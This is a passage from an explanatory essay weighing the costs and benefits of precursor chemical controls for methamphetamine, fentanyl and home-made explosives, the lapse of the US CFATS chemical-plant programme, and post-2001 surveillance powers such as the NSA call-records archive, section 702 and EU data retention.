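| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | −35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

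Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%. Coincidence is unlikely, because the closures were sudden and hospitals, treatment centres and police each recorded the effect separately. Property crime and violent crime showed no sign of a substantial fall, although many people had blamed the drug for both.

The public health researcher Harold Pollack considered the benefits useful but fleeting. In *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, he attributed the recovery to the many ways in which suppliers can find new manufacturing processes. That is a fair reading, but the operation also restricted liberty very little. The DEA acted against two companies, and nobody with a cold had to show identification. More than a year of reduced hospital admissions seems worth that small restriction. A government cannot count on repeating the result, because it depended on so few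 suppliers handling so much of the supply.

### Cold medicine behind the counter

Congress tightened the rules several times after 1988. The first law covered bulk powder, and later laws added some tablets and larger retail sales. Each law left some products uncontrolled, and drug producers switched to those. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) traces how this extended the controls from chemical wholesalers to the pharmacy counter. Monitoring that had covered a small number of companies came to cover anyone buying a decongestant.

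Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing the two precursors. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the packets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers. Congress extended these rules, including the logbook, to the whole country with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which it passed in March 2006 as part of the bill renewing the PATRIOT Act, a counter-terrorism law.

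Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had restrictions with those that did not yet. The number of laboratories was already falling before most of the laws took effect, so in a simple before-and-after comparison the whole decline would have looked like an effect of the laws. The method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes common to all states and lasting differences between them. The researchers also allowed each state its own trend.

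The restrictions cut the number of laboratories that police discovered by an estimated 36%, from an average of roughly 14 per state per month to about nine. Discoveries fell by 32% for the smallest laboratories and 54% for medium-sized ones. They fell by 22% for the largest, but that drop could have been due to chance. Total production capacity within a state fell by about a quarter.

The true effect on laboratories may have been larger. Some police departments used the logbooks to visit people whose names kept appearing, which would have helped them find a larger share of the remaining laboratories. Dobkin and colleagues give the example of a law that halves the number of laboratories but makes each one 10% more likely to be found. Police would then find 0.5 × 1.1 = 55% as many as before, so a 50% fall would look like a 45% fall.

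Drug use, however, did not measurably change. The estimated effect on price ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89 per gram, against an average of $49, and purity, if anything, rose slightly. The share of workers and hospital patients testing positive stayed about the same, as did arrests. The tests show only whether someone has taken the drug in the previous few days, so they would largely miss regular users cutting down without stopping. Still, the test results and the steady price together make a large fall in consumption unlikely.

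Whether the laws passed the proportionality test therefore depends on their aim. If the aim was to reduce methamphetamine use, they probably failed at the second step, because they did not reduce it. But they did reduce the number of home laboratories, which catch fire and leave toxic waste in houses where children live, so they met that step if this was the aim.

Five fewer laboratories per state per month is about 3,000 fewer a year across the country. Suppose that 20 million people a year each lose three minutes showing identification and signing the log, and that their time is worth $20 an hour. The lost time is then worth $20 million a year, or about $6,700 for each laboratory avoided. A laboratory fire can easily do more damage than that. On these invented figures, the inconvenience was worth it even if drug use did not change.

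The calculation leaves out the money that people avoiding the pharmacy counter spent for years on a decongestant that probably did not work. Many manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine with phenylephrine, which shops could still sell from open shelves. In September 2023, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration voted unanimously that phenylephrine taken by mouth does not work as a decongestant, and in 2024 the agency proposed withdrawing it from oral decongestants.

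Many states have since replaced the paper logbook with a shared electronic system that can block a sale while the customer is at the counter. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker concluded that prescription-only laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but are unlikely to change drug use much, because production may move out of state. Both states dropped the requirement in January 2022 and went back to identification and purchase records. This partial reversal is consistent with the ratchet, although the requirement they removed, a visit to the doctor, was much more burdensome than the checks that remained.

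### When production moves elsewhere

Displacement is the usual explanation for why drug use did not change even though there were fewer laboratories. By the DEA's estimates, which Dobkin and colleagues cite, smaller domestic laboratories supplied only 35% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004, and seizures at the south-western border suggested that Mexico was the largest source. Identification checks at American pharmacies do not affect Mexican factories that buy their chemicals in bulk.

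*Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, a comparison of patients at one hospital two decades apart, cites DEA figures for 2007 to 2015. The price of a pure gram of methamphetamine fell from $152 to $66, and average purity rose from 56% to 92%. Precursor laws may not have caused these changes, since Mexican producers could have expanded anyway, but the laws clearly failed to keep the drug scarce or weak.

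Displacement can also change who runs the trade. The Czech Republic had an unusual market in which many small producers made methamphetamine for themselves and people they knew. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that controls did not clearly suppress that market, while organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved in it. The paper's conclusion is tentative, but it is plausible that controls give gangs that can get round them an advantage over amateurs who cannot.

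The recent history of fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, suggests that displacement is not inevitable. US deaths from synthetic opioids peaked at about 76,000 in 2023, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by more than a third. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues combined American and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions and concluded that the trade had suffered a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

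A university press release, Driscoll's *Study* (2026), more confidently gave restrictions on precursors in China as the most likely cause of the fall in deaths. The best evidence against a purely American explanation is that deaths also fell in Canada, which had very different drug policies. The release also noted that the decline had lasted longer than experts expected, even though producers could still turn to other chemicals. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that lower purity doesn't prove lower supply, because dealers may be selling as many pills as before with less fentanyl in each. Weaker pills would still save lives, but dealers could have diluted them for reasons unconnected with China. The claim that Chinese controls reduced American deaths is therefore probable at best.

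If the link is real, it fits the experience of 1995, when the disruption also began with manufacturers and wholesalers. The pharmacy laws applied to retail sales, where innocent buyers are most numerous and large illicit producers do not shop.

### Europe's lengthening list

Criminal chemists can also get around a list by using a chemical that isn't on it. EU officials call a substance created for this purpose a designer precursor. It is chemically related to a controlled substance and has no known lawful use outside research. Designer precursors appeared around 2010, and in 2023 they made up about 90% of the 142.5 tonnes of key drug precursors that European authorities seized, according to the European Commission. Seizures are a skewed sample because they depend on what customs officers look for, but a share that high suggests the older controls had made the listed chemicals hard to divert.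 It also means much of the paperwork now concerns chemicals that criminals have largely stopped using.

That paperwork falls on lawful traders. The EU had about 4,000 active licences and registrations for drug precursors in 2023, and around 92% of the companies were small or medium-sized. The Commission estimated that obtaining and checking customers' declarations of use costs €22.5 million a year, or about €6,400 for each of the roughly 3,500 companies that must do it. The declarations are on paper, and sellers have no good way to tell whether they are true. Of 81 companies in an earlier survey, 29 thought the rules imposed an unnecessary burden and 29 thought the burden acceptable. Few respondents complained about suspicious transaction reports, perhaps because a seller has to write one only when something looks wrong.

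In December 2025 the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the two that now cover trade inside the EU and trade with other countries. According to eucrim's *Fight against Drugs*, it would introduce faster procedures for controlling new substances, real-time reporting of significant seizures and a ban on certain designer precursors. The proposal was still going through the legislative process in June 2026, according to *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026), written for the European Parliament.

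The list of controlled drug precursors is still growing. The EU's drugs agency, the EUDA (2026), announced controls on nine more, which took effect on 18 September 2026. Eight are linked to synthetic cathinones, a family of stimulants, and one to amphetamine. The agency had first assessed how criminals used each chemical and how controls would affect lawful industry.

Regulators can never catch up by adding substances one at a time, so several countries, including the United States, Canada and China, now control whole families of related chemicals. The UN's drug commission took a similar step in March 2024. It voted to control several chemicals, most of which had never been found in an illegal laboratory, even though the treaty calls for evidence that criminals are using a substance.

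This makes the list longer and the standard of proof lower, but banning a chemical that no lawful business uses leads to the monitoring of almost nobody. The number of innocent buyers whom the rules affect is a better measure of surveillance than the number of controlled substances. Controls on nine obscure chemicals affect fewer of those buyers than controls on one popular cold remedy.

### Bomb ingredients

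On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made largely from fertiliser. It killed 168 people, more than any other home-made bomb in American history. Congress did not order a national system for registering buyers of that fertiliser until 2007. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published draft rules in 2011 and had not completed them more than a decade later. Farmers and fertiliser dealers had good reason to dislike the idea, and the bombing was not enough to overcome their resistance.

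A far-right extremist used a similar bomb in Oslo on 22 July 2011, killing eight people before he shot 69 others on the island of Utøya. Several months earlier, Norwegian customs had given the security police his name on a list of people who had ordered from a chemical dealer in Poland. His purchase was small and legal, and the security police did not follow it up before the attack. Monitoring had flagged the purchase, but this could help only if someone had the time and a reason to investigate.

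The EU was already discussing a proposal when the Oslo bomb went off, and its first regulation on explosives precursors, Regulation 98/2013, applied from September 2014. It set up two lists of chemicals. For chemicals on the first list, each country chose whether to ban, license or only register sales to the public above certain concentrations. Anyone could still buy chemicals on the second list, but sellers had to report suspicious transactions.

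Terrorists kept using home-made explosives, in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. In 2018 the European Commission concluded that the restrictions had had some effect but did not keep the chemicals away from bombers. Many sellers did not know their products were on the lists, enforcement was uneven, and the rules varied between countries. The Commission estimated that terrorist attacks with explosives cost the EU €778.8 million in 2015 and €586.3 million in 2016, counting deaths, injuries and damage. The average is about €680 million, so a regulation that prevented a tenth of such losses would justify spending up to €68 million a year. Those years were unusually bad, however, and the regulation would prevent much smaller losses in a quiet year.

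The Commission also withheld details of individual incidents to avoid exposing weaknesses or endangering investigations. This is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot check how many plots the controls disrupted. The evidence on bomb precursor controls is in any case much poorer than the evidence on methamphetamine controls, because attacks are rare and bombs have no street price that would show researchers when the ingredients had become scarce.

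A stricter regulation, 2019/1148, has applied since February 2021. Countries can no longer simply register sales to the public and must either ban them or issue licences. A licensing authority has to consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker solution or a substitute would do, and whether the applicant has criminal convictions anywhere in the EU, according to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019). The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) appears to show that at least 16 EU countries have chosen a ban and eight have chosen licensing, in some cases for only a few substances.

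A ban restricts people more than a licence does but involves less surveillance, so it is not obvious which a court should call less intrusive. A hobbyist in France cannot buy the chemical and leaves no record. A hobbyist in Sweden may be able to get it, but only after telling the authorities what it is for and letting them check for a criminal record.

The regulation still lets companies buy restricted chemicals, but sellers must check these customers as well. The seller records the identity of the person placing the order, the company's registration details and the intended use, and considers whether that use fits the company's trade. Sellers need to check a regular customer only once a year if its orders have not changed much. They keep the information for 18 months. Anyone who considers a transaction suspicious, including the operator of an online marketplace, must report it within 24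 hours to a national contact point that is open day and night. These limits are fairly careful, because routine records stay with the seller for a set period and the police receive only the cases that somebody found suspicious.

The Commission began evaluating the 2019 regulation in 2025, held a public consultation from March to June, and was still working on the evaluation in November. The United States has no general equivalent of the regulation. *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks by Restricting Access to Explosive Precursor Chemicals* (US National Academies, 2018) compared bans, licences and registers for retail sales, and called for a fuller analysis of costs and benefits before the government chose among them.

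Displacement probably works differently for bombs than for drugs. A drug producer makes thousands of sales and can spend the profits on new suppliers and new chemistry, while a lone bomber usually acts once, has little money and may have no criminal contacts. A four-month delay matters little in a drug market, but it may give police time to find a bomb plotter, and each failed purchase gives a seller a chance to report the plotter. But controls on chemicals may prevent a bombing without preventing an attack, because terrorists can switch to other weapons. In July 2016, with the first regulation in force, a man in Nice killed 86 people by driving a lorry into a crowd.

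### The chemical-plant programme that lapsed

A terrorist might also steal chemicals from a factory or blow up the factory itself. In 2006 Congress told DHS to set security standards for the most dangerous sites, and the programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), began in 2007. Sites had to report holding more than a set amount of any of some 300 chemicals. Officials then decided which sites were high-risk. By 2023 these numbered about 3,200 of roughly 45,000, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the auditors who work for Congress. High-risk sites had to write security plans that met 18 standards, on matters from fences to computer security, and inspectors checked that the sites followed their plans.

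From December 2015, the programme also let companies submit the names and birth dates of employees and visitors who would have unescorted access to dangerous areas. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the DHS agency in charge, compared them with the government's terrorist watchlist. By July 2023 it was vetting about 9,000 names a month. *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023), written by CISA's head of chemical security, reported that the vetting had identified "more than 10" people with possible ties to terrorism over its lifetime. DHS later gave the figure as 13 out of about 500,000.

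That is one match for every 38,000 people. Being on the watchlist also indicates suspected links and doesn't prove that someone was planning anything. But vetting cost the government only about $500,000 a year, or roughly $8 a person over the life of the scheme. At that price, it would break even if it prevented one attack as costly as the Fort Hood shooting, at $100 million, every 200 years. If we include the companies' costs and the effect on people matched by mistake, it would have to prevent attacks more often, but probably not implausibly often. A low yield doesn't make a check disproportionate if the check is cheap, narrow and aimed at people who will be near tonnes of toxic gas.

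The inspections produced more visible results. CISA carried out about 160 a month, and more than a third found a security gap, such as an unmonitored alarm or missing background checks. Nobody knows whether a terrorist would have used these gaps.

CFATS had a sunset clause, and Congress had renewed the programme several times. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. The Senate was about to leave for its summer break and could pass the bill in time only if no senator objected. Rand Paul objected, as Axios (2023) reported, and the programme expired on 28 July.

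CISA could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, inspect the sites or vet their staff. Four months later, Murray estimated that at least 200 more sites had acquired dangerous chemicals without coming under the rules, and argued that CISA would probably have identified someone with terrorist links in that time. Based on past vetting, the chance of that was about even. Vetting found 13 matches in 92 months, or about one every seven months, which gives a 43% chance of at least one match in four months. Applying the rate per name checked, 13 in 500,000, to the 36,000 people who went unchecked gives a 61% chance.

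The programme had still not returned in September 2026. CISA offers companies voluntary advice through a scheme called ChemLock, but it has cut most on-site assessments. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Representatives of the six companies and three trade associations that GAO interviewed considered the loss of vetting their biggest security problem, because companies cannot check the watchlist themselves. CISA has never assessed how the lapse affected security, and its old inspection data are no longer in a state that auditors can use. Attacks on chemical plants were already extremely rare, so several years without one would say little about the lapse's effect.

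CFATS should have survived under Higgs's account of the ratchet. It had a bureau with experienced staff, an industry that wanted it to continue and the support of almost the whole House. But its sunset clause meant that Congress had to pass a new law by a fixed date to keep it, and one senator's objection was enough to stop that. The statute also expired first, while most of the staff stayed for more than another year, which is the reverse of the order Higgs's ranking would suggest.

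This one exception refutes the idea of a universal ratchet, but it does not show how common the pattern is. Congress did not decide that the programme was excessive, and the programme may well have been worth keeping. More surprisingly, DHS later declined to restore part of it. In August 2026, the department rejected GAO's recommendation that CISA develop a voluntary form of vetting and seek new legal authority if needed, citing legal problems, limited resources and the privacy of the people whose names it would collect.

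## Surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001

The hijackers of 11 September 2001 took flying lessons, bought airline tickets and carried small knives. They did not have to buy a listed chemical or smuggle a gun. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for Congress and the president, found that the plot cost al-Qaeda between $400,000 and $500,000. The attacks killed 2,977 people and did about $200 billion of damage by Mueller and Stewart's estimate, or at least $400,000 for every dollar al-Qaeda spent.

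About $300,000 of the money passed through the hijackers' accounts at American banks, and no bank filed a suspicious transaction report on it before the attacks. The plot was cheap for the damage it did, but it took 19 men, helpers in Germany and the United Arab Emirates, and more than two years of planning. All this left traces in travel, telephone and bank records, and officials hoped wider surveillance would find such traces in time to stop the next plot.

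### Why officials wanted more records

In early 2000 the Central Intelligence Agency learned that one of the future hijackers had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on a watchlist until August 2001. The 9/11 Commission criticised a "need-to-know" culture in which officials faced no penalty for failing to share information, and called for a "need-to-share" culture instead. Congress responded with a 2004 law that created a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center. The Center for Public Integrity notes that the law also ordered the creation of an "Information Sharing Environment" to move terrorism data between agencies.

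These findings support sharing what agencies already know about suspects. They provide little evidence about whether agencies should collect more about everyone else, and an agency that cannot find two known names in its own files may do no better with more data. Need-to-know rules had also protected privacy, because data that few officials can see are hard to use for other purposes.

The case for broad collection depended more on fear of plotters whom nobody had identified. Mueller and Stewart report that intelligence estimates at the time put as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives inside the United States. If that was roughly right, following leads from known suspects would miss most of them. Government lawyers later told a court that terrorists' calls were hidden among billions of others, and that "if we archive the data now" investigators could search it once they had a suspect's number.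 A wiretap doesn't allow this, because it records only what happens after it starts. But telephone companies already had to keep billing records for 18 months, so the archive mainly added older records and the ability to search several companies' customers at once.

### From a secret order to a secret court

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect data inside the United States without a warrant. The NSA could collect the contents of certain international calls and emails, as well as bulk telephone and internet metadata (records of who contacted whom and when, but not what they said). The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, traces what followed in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

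Each authorisation lasted 30 to 60 days and required a finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed. The president kept renewing the authorisation until 2007. In effect the programme had a very short sunset clause, but the president, who had wanted the power, also decided whether to renew it, and there was no public debate. Inspectors general from five agencies concluded in 2009 that the programme had gradually become "a permanent surveillance tool".

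The government sought a court order for the NSA's collection of call records partly because the telephone companies supplying them wanted legal protection. The companies had grown nervous after the *New York Times* revealed in December 2005 that the NSA was intercepting messages without warrants. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress had created in 1978 to approve national security wiretaps, issued the order, giving the collection a firmer legal basis. The court met in secret and normally heard only the government's side.

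The order relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act. A 1998 law had let the FBI obtain records from four kinds of business, including vehicle rental firms, if specific facts suggested that the customer was a foreign agent. Section 215 extended this to "any tangible things" held by anyone and removed the requirement for such facts. From March 2006 the FBI had to show that the records were relevant to an authorised investigation. The court accepted the government's argument that everybody's call records were relevant because its method of finding terrorists worked only with all of them. By that reasoning almost any large database is relevant, so the requirement Congress had just added restricted the FBI very little.

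Section 215 had a sunset clause, and Congress argued for months over whether to renew it, but nobody in the public debate mentioned the plan to use it for bulk collection. A renewal vote is a poor safeguard if the public does not know what the power will be used for.

### From one suspect to 64,000 people

Certain telephone companies sent the NSA nearly all their new call records every day, under orders that the court renewed about every 90 days. Most of the records were for calls within the United States. They held the numbers, time and length of each call, but no names or conversations, and the NSA had the companies remove data on which mobile phone tower a caller had used. The NSA kept the records for up to five years.

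Analysts could search the database only by starting from a "seed", usually a telephone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find a reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts, that the seed was associated with a terrorist group. The software then listed every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out, a process called contact chaining. If each number has *d* contacts and no contacts overlap, step *h* reaches *d*^*h* numbers.

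| Step from the suspect | 40 contacts each | 75 contacts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 75 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 5,625 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 421,875 |

People often quoted 2.5 million for the case with 40 contacts. *MetaPhone* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2013) traced this figure to a fourth multiplication, which adds everyone the 64,000 had called. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had seen the system working, described a search that stopped at the third step, so 64,000 is the better figure for this example.

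Real networks differ from the formula because friends tend to know each other, which makes the true total smaller, and because many people call the same numbers, which makes it larger. Mayer and Mutchler collected call data from several hundred volunteers. Only two of them had called each other, but T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5% of the volunteers, putting each person who called it two steps from everyone else who did. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and NSA technicians could remove such high-volume numbers before analysts searched.

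A narrower programme later replaced this one and followed contacts for only two steps. Its figures give a rough idea of which effect is larger. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, 14 court orders in one year produced 434 million records on more than 19 million telephone numbers. That is about 1.4 million numbers per order, whereas the formula with 40 contacts predicts 1,600.

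Each step also lowers the base rate. Suppose a suspect regularly calls four unknown accomplices. They make up one in ten of the 40 people at the first step, but investigators who cannot tell which step matters must search for them among some 64,000. Analysts evidently discarded nearly everything, since in the first three years of court approval the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 telephone numbers.

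Analysts could later return to numbers they had discarded. From 2012 the court allowed the NSA to run all approved seeds automatically and keep the results in a separate "corporate store". With about 300 seeds a year and 75 contacts for each number, the store could hold records on more than 120 million numbers, although overlap would reduce the total. The rule about seeds did not apply to searches of the store, which analysts could make for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without suspecting the person they looked up. The same board later judged that the programme had minimal value against terrorism, and Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection in 2015.

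### Section 702 and searches for Americans

In 2008, Congress gave the interception of messages its own legal basis in section 702 of an amended surveillance law. Section 702 allows the government to obtain the contents of calls, emails and other messages from American communications companies if the target is a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad. Once a year, the court reviews the categories of intelligence the government wants and its rules for choosing targets and handling data. The court does not approve each target individually, although it would for a wiretap on someone in the United States.

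Officials may not target Americans, but they collect the messages an American sends to a target. They can then search the collected data using the American's name, telephone number or email address. Critics call this a backdoor search, because officials would have needed a warrant to read the same messages directly. Defenders reply that the government obtained the messages lawfully, and that an agent who learns of a plot should be able to check what is already in the files. Their reply applies the 9/11 Commission's argument about sharing to private correspondence. The argument is strongest when agents have a lead and the threat is urgent, and much weaker when they make such searches routinely.

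The programme is more selective than the telephone archive, since each target is a particular person or account, but it collects what people wrote. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report* notes another rise in the number of targets, in line with earlier years, and a new use. In April 2025 the court approved collection aimed at the drug trade, after rejecting the government's request that February. Section 702 had never been limited to terrorism, and Congress had expressly added drug trafficking to the law's definition of foreign intelligence in 2024, so the extension was made openly.

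### Records without a judge, and searches without notice

A national security letter is a written demand for records that an FBI official can send to a telephone company, bank or credit agency without asking a judge. The FBI can use it to obtain customer details, lists of calls or financial records, but not the contents of messages, and the recipient is usually forbidden to tell anyone. Before 2001 the FBI needed specific facts linking the customer to a foreign power. The Patriot Act required only that the records be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, so agents could ask about a suspect's acquaintances. It also let the heads of local FBI offices sign the letters. The Justice Department's inspector general counted about 8,500 requests in 2000 and more than 56,000 in 2004. The power has no expiry date, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) still sends Congress annual figures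 on national security requests.

Delayed-notice warrants, nicknamed "sneak and peek" warrants, require a judge's approval. Police normally announce a search and leave a copy of the warrant. Under section 213 of the Patriot Act, they can instead enter secretly, look around and take photographs. They can wait up to 30 days to tell the occupant, or longer if a judge extends the delay. The judge must find that immediate notice could have a harmful result, such as a suspect fleeing or destroying evidence. Officers generally may not take anything away.

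Very few delayed-notice search warrants concern terrorism, although the Patriot Act was a response to it. Common Dreams (2014) reported an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which found that only 51 of 11,129 requests in 2013, or 0.5%, concerned terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021), courts issued close to 20,000 of these warrants in fiscal 2020, more than 70% of them for drug cases and fewer than 250 for terrorism investigations. The U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* puts the drug share at 72% and shows that judges refused only 73 of 16,987 requests.

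Civil liberties groups cite these figures as a clear case of function creep, and the figures show a wide gap between how politicians presented the power and how police use it. But Congress wrote section 213 to cover evidence of any federal crime, so anyone who read the bill could have foreseen its use in drug cases. Two of the main court rulings on secret searches before 2001 concerned suspected methamphetamine laboratories, and police had wanted clearer authority for drug cases for years. This supports Higgs's account of officials using a crisis to pass plans they already had. The searches are also more targeted than the collection of call records, because each needs a judge's approval and evidence about a particular place or device. A drug warrant may therefore be justified even though terrorism is a poor reason for having the law.

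### Fusion centres

State and local governments set up fusion centres after 2001, with federal money, to combine information from police forces and federal agencies. In October 2012 a US Senate investigations subcommittee published a two-year study of the centres, which found that the Department of Homeland Security could not say exactly how much it had spent on them since 2003. The department's estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

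The investigators read 610 reports that officials at the centres had drafted over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS reviewers had cancelled 188 of them, some because they contained nothing useful and others because they might have broken privacy rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published, 94 had some connection to possible terrorism. The investigators found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

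DHS called the study outdated and misleading. The complaint had some merit, because the subcommittee examined only one type of intelligence report, and the centres also answer police enquiries and pass on federal warnings. But these reports were the main way for local information to reach Washington, and the centres were supposed to improve that flow. Many centres had meanwhile broadened their work to all crimes and natural disasters. This was nearly inevitable, since a local office set up to look for terrorists will go years without finding one. The network still has about 80 centres.

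### Registering foreign visitors

In September 2002 the Justice Department began the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System. Officials fingerprinted, photographed and questioned certain visitors as they arrived. They also ordered men and boys aged 16 or over who were already in the country on temporary visas to report to immigration offices. The order covered citizens of North Korea and of 24 countries with large Muslim populations.

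About 83,000 people came forward under that order. The government started deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 of them, often for overstaying a visa. Officials said that 11 had suspected links to terrorism, but the scheme produced no known terrorism conviction. An al-Qaeda member in hiding had strong reason not to turn up, so the scheme mainly collected information on people willing to obey it. It also damaged relations with communities whose members might have reported a real plot.

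DHS ended the scheme in stages. In 2003 it dropped the requirement to report again each year, in 2011 it removed all 25 countries from the list, and in December 2016 it abolished the regulations. The underlying statute remained, and in 2025 DHS used it to require millions of other foreigners to register, this time openly as an immigration measure.

### Europe's retention directive

Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people in March 2004. France, Ireland, Sweden and the United Kingdom proposed Europe-wide retention of communications data the following month. The plan stalled until July 2005, when suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport system. The European Parliament approved a version of the plan within six months of that attack.

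Directive 2006/24 required telephone and internet companies to keep data on all their customers for between six months and two years, with each country choosing the period. The data showed who had contacted whom, when, for how long and by what means, and where mobile phones were at the start of a call. They did not include the contents of messages.

The directive left the data with the companies, unlike the NSA's archive, and police had to request particular records under national rules. But it was broader in that it covered location and served the investigation of "serious crime", which each country could define for itself, so it was designed to be used in ordinary policing. Within a few years national authorities were making about two million requests a year. After the Madrid bombings, a telephone card found in an unexploded bomb led police to some of the bombers within days. This is good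 evidence that call data help to solve crimes, but it does not show that companies must keep everyone's data for two years. The EU's highest court annulled the directive in 2014.

### A trillion dollars

Increased domestic security cost the United States more than $1 trillion in the decade after the attacks, according to Mueller and Stewart. Governments and companies spent $690 billion of this directly. The rest was indirect costs, such as $100 billion for airport delays and $32 billion for extra road deaths among people who drove short distances to avoid those delays. The total excludes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

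Their first break-even analysis covered the government's share of the new spending, which was $75 billion a year by 2009. It assumed that this spending removed 45% of the risk, whereas they later assumed half. On that first assumption, the spending would have had to prevent 1,667 attacks a year to break even, more than four a day, each doing $100 million of damage. A car bomb in New York's Times Square might have done roughly that much damage in 2010.

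These totals are weak evidence against surveillance, because most of the money went on other things. The increase in intelligence spending was about $15 billion a year. If it had produced the whole 45% reduction, a very generous assumption, it would have broken even if an attack like that of 2001 would otherwise have occurred every six years. Surveillance is often cheap if the loss of privacy is not counted.

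Defenders of the spending can say that it prevented attacks. Mueller and Stewart answer that terrorism deaths in the United States would have to rise 35-fold, to more than 3,000 a year, before the risk reached the level that regulators usually consider unacceptable. They argue that the toll would have been far lower than that even if every plot exposed since 2001 had succeeded. This argument is persuasive for the plotters whom police caught, who were mostly amateurs, but less so for more capable people who may have given up or never managed to enter the country. Still, the number of deaths prevented by deterrence would have to be enormous for the risk to reach that level without it, and nobody has produced evidence of deterrence on that scale.

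The risk also looked much greater in 2001. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later recalled that any security expert would have predicted "dozens and dozens" of similar attacks over several years, and the anthrax letters that autumn made this more believable. On Mueller and Stewart's own figures, spending the $75 billion would have been justified for someone who expected an attack like that of 2001 every year, but not for someone who put the yearly chance at 50%, which reduced the expected benefit to $45 billion.

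The early surveillance decisions are easier to defend than the later renewals. By 2005 the FBI had not found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country, which should have lowered estimates of the danger. Yet its director told senators that year, "I remain very concerned about what we are not seeing". Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows's explanation that a politician who supports more security can treat quiet years as proof that it works and a new attack as proof that the country needs more, while one who proposes cuts will be blamed for any attack that follows.

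## Audits, court rulings and expiry dates, 2013 to 2026

In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups behind it could not prove that the government had monitored them. Almost nobody could have proved it, because the surveillance was secret. Later that year Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. On 5 June the *Guardian* published one of them, an order requiring a Verizon company to give the NSA its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), one of those customers, sued within a week. Over the following years judges, auditors and legislators publicly examined surveillance powers that the government had until then assessed mostly in private.

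### The 54 plots

Officials defended the programmes by citing the number of plots they said had been stopped. President Barack Obama said in Berlin that June that the programmes had averted at least 50 threats, and General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, soon put the number at 54. By his breakdown, 12 of the 54 were cases of support for terrorism, such as raising money, and only 13 had any connection to the United States. *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014), written for the think tank New America, examined Obama's claim.

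The figure also combined two different programmes. Most of the cases involved section 702, which targets foreigners abroad. Only 12 involved the archive of Americans' telephone records, which had caused most of the public anger. At a Senate hearing in October 2013, Alexander accepted that the archive had been decisive in only one case, or perhaps two.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the 12 cases with access to classified files. It had "not identified a single instance" of a threat to the United States in which the archive made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation (quoted in Leahy, 2014). A review group that Obama appointed also found that the programme was not essential.

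The board did find one case in seven years in which the archive had arguably identified an unknown suspect. Basaaly Moalin, a taxi driver in San Diego, had helped send about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the archive. Bergen and colleagues noted that the FBI waited two months after receiving his number before investigating, although officials had praised the archive for its speed. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld Moalin's conviction but ruled that the bulk collection had been illegal. The judges, who had read the classified record, wrote that it did not support the impression officials had given of the archive's importance to the case.

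Officials also argued that the archive could have exposed the September 11 plot. One of the future hijackers had telephoned a known al-Qaeda house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had intercepted the calls without realising that he was in the United States. The board answered that the NSA already had the Yemeni number, so the government could have asked telephone companies who was calling it without collecting everybody else's records.

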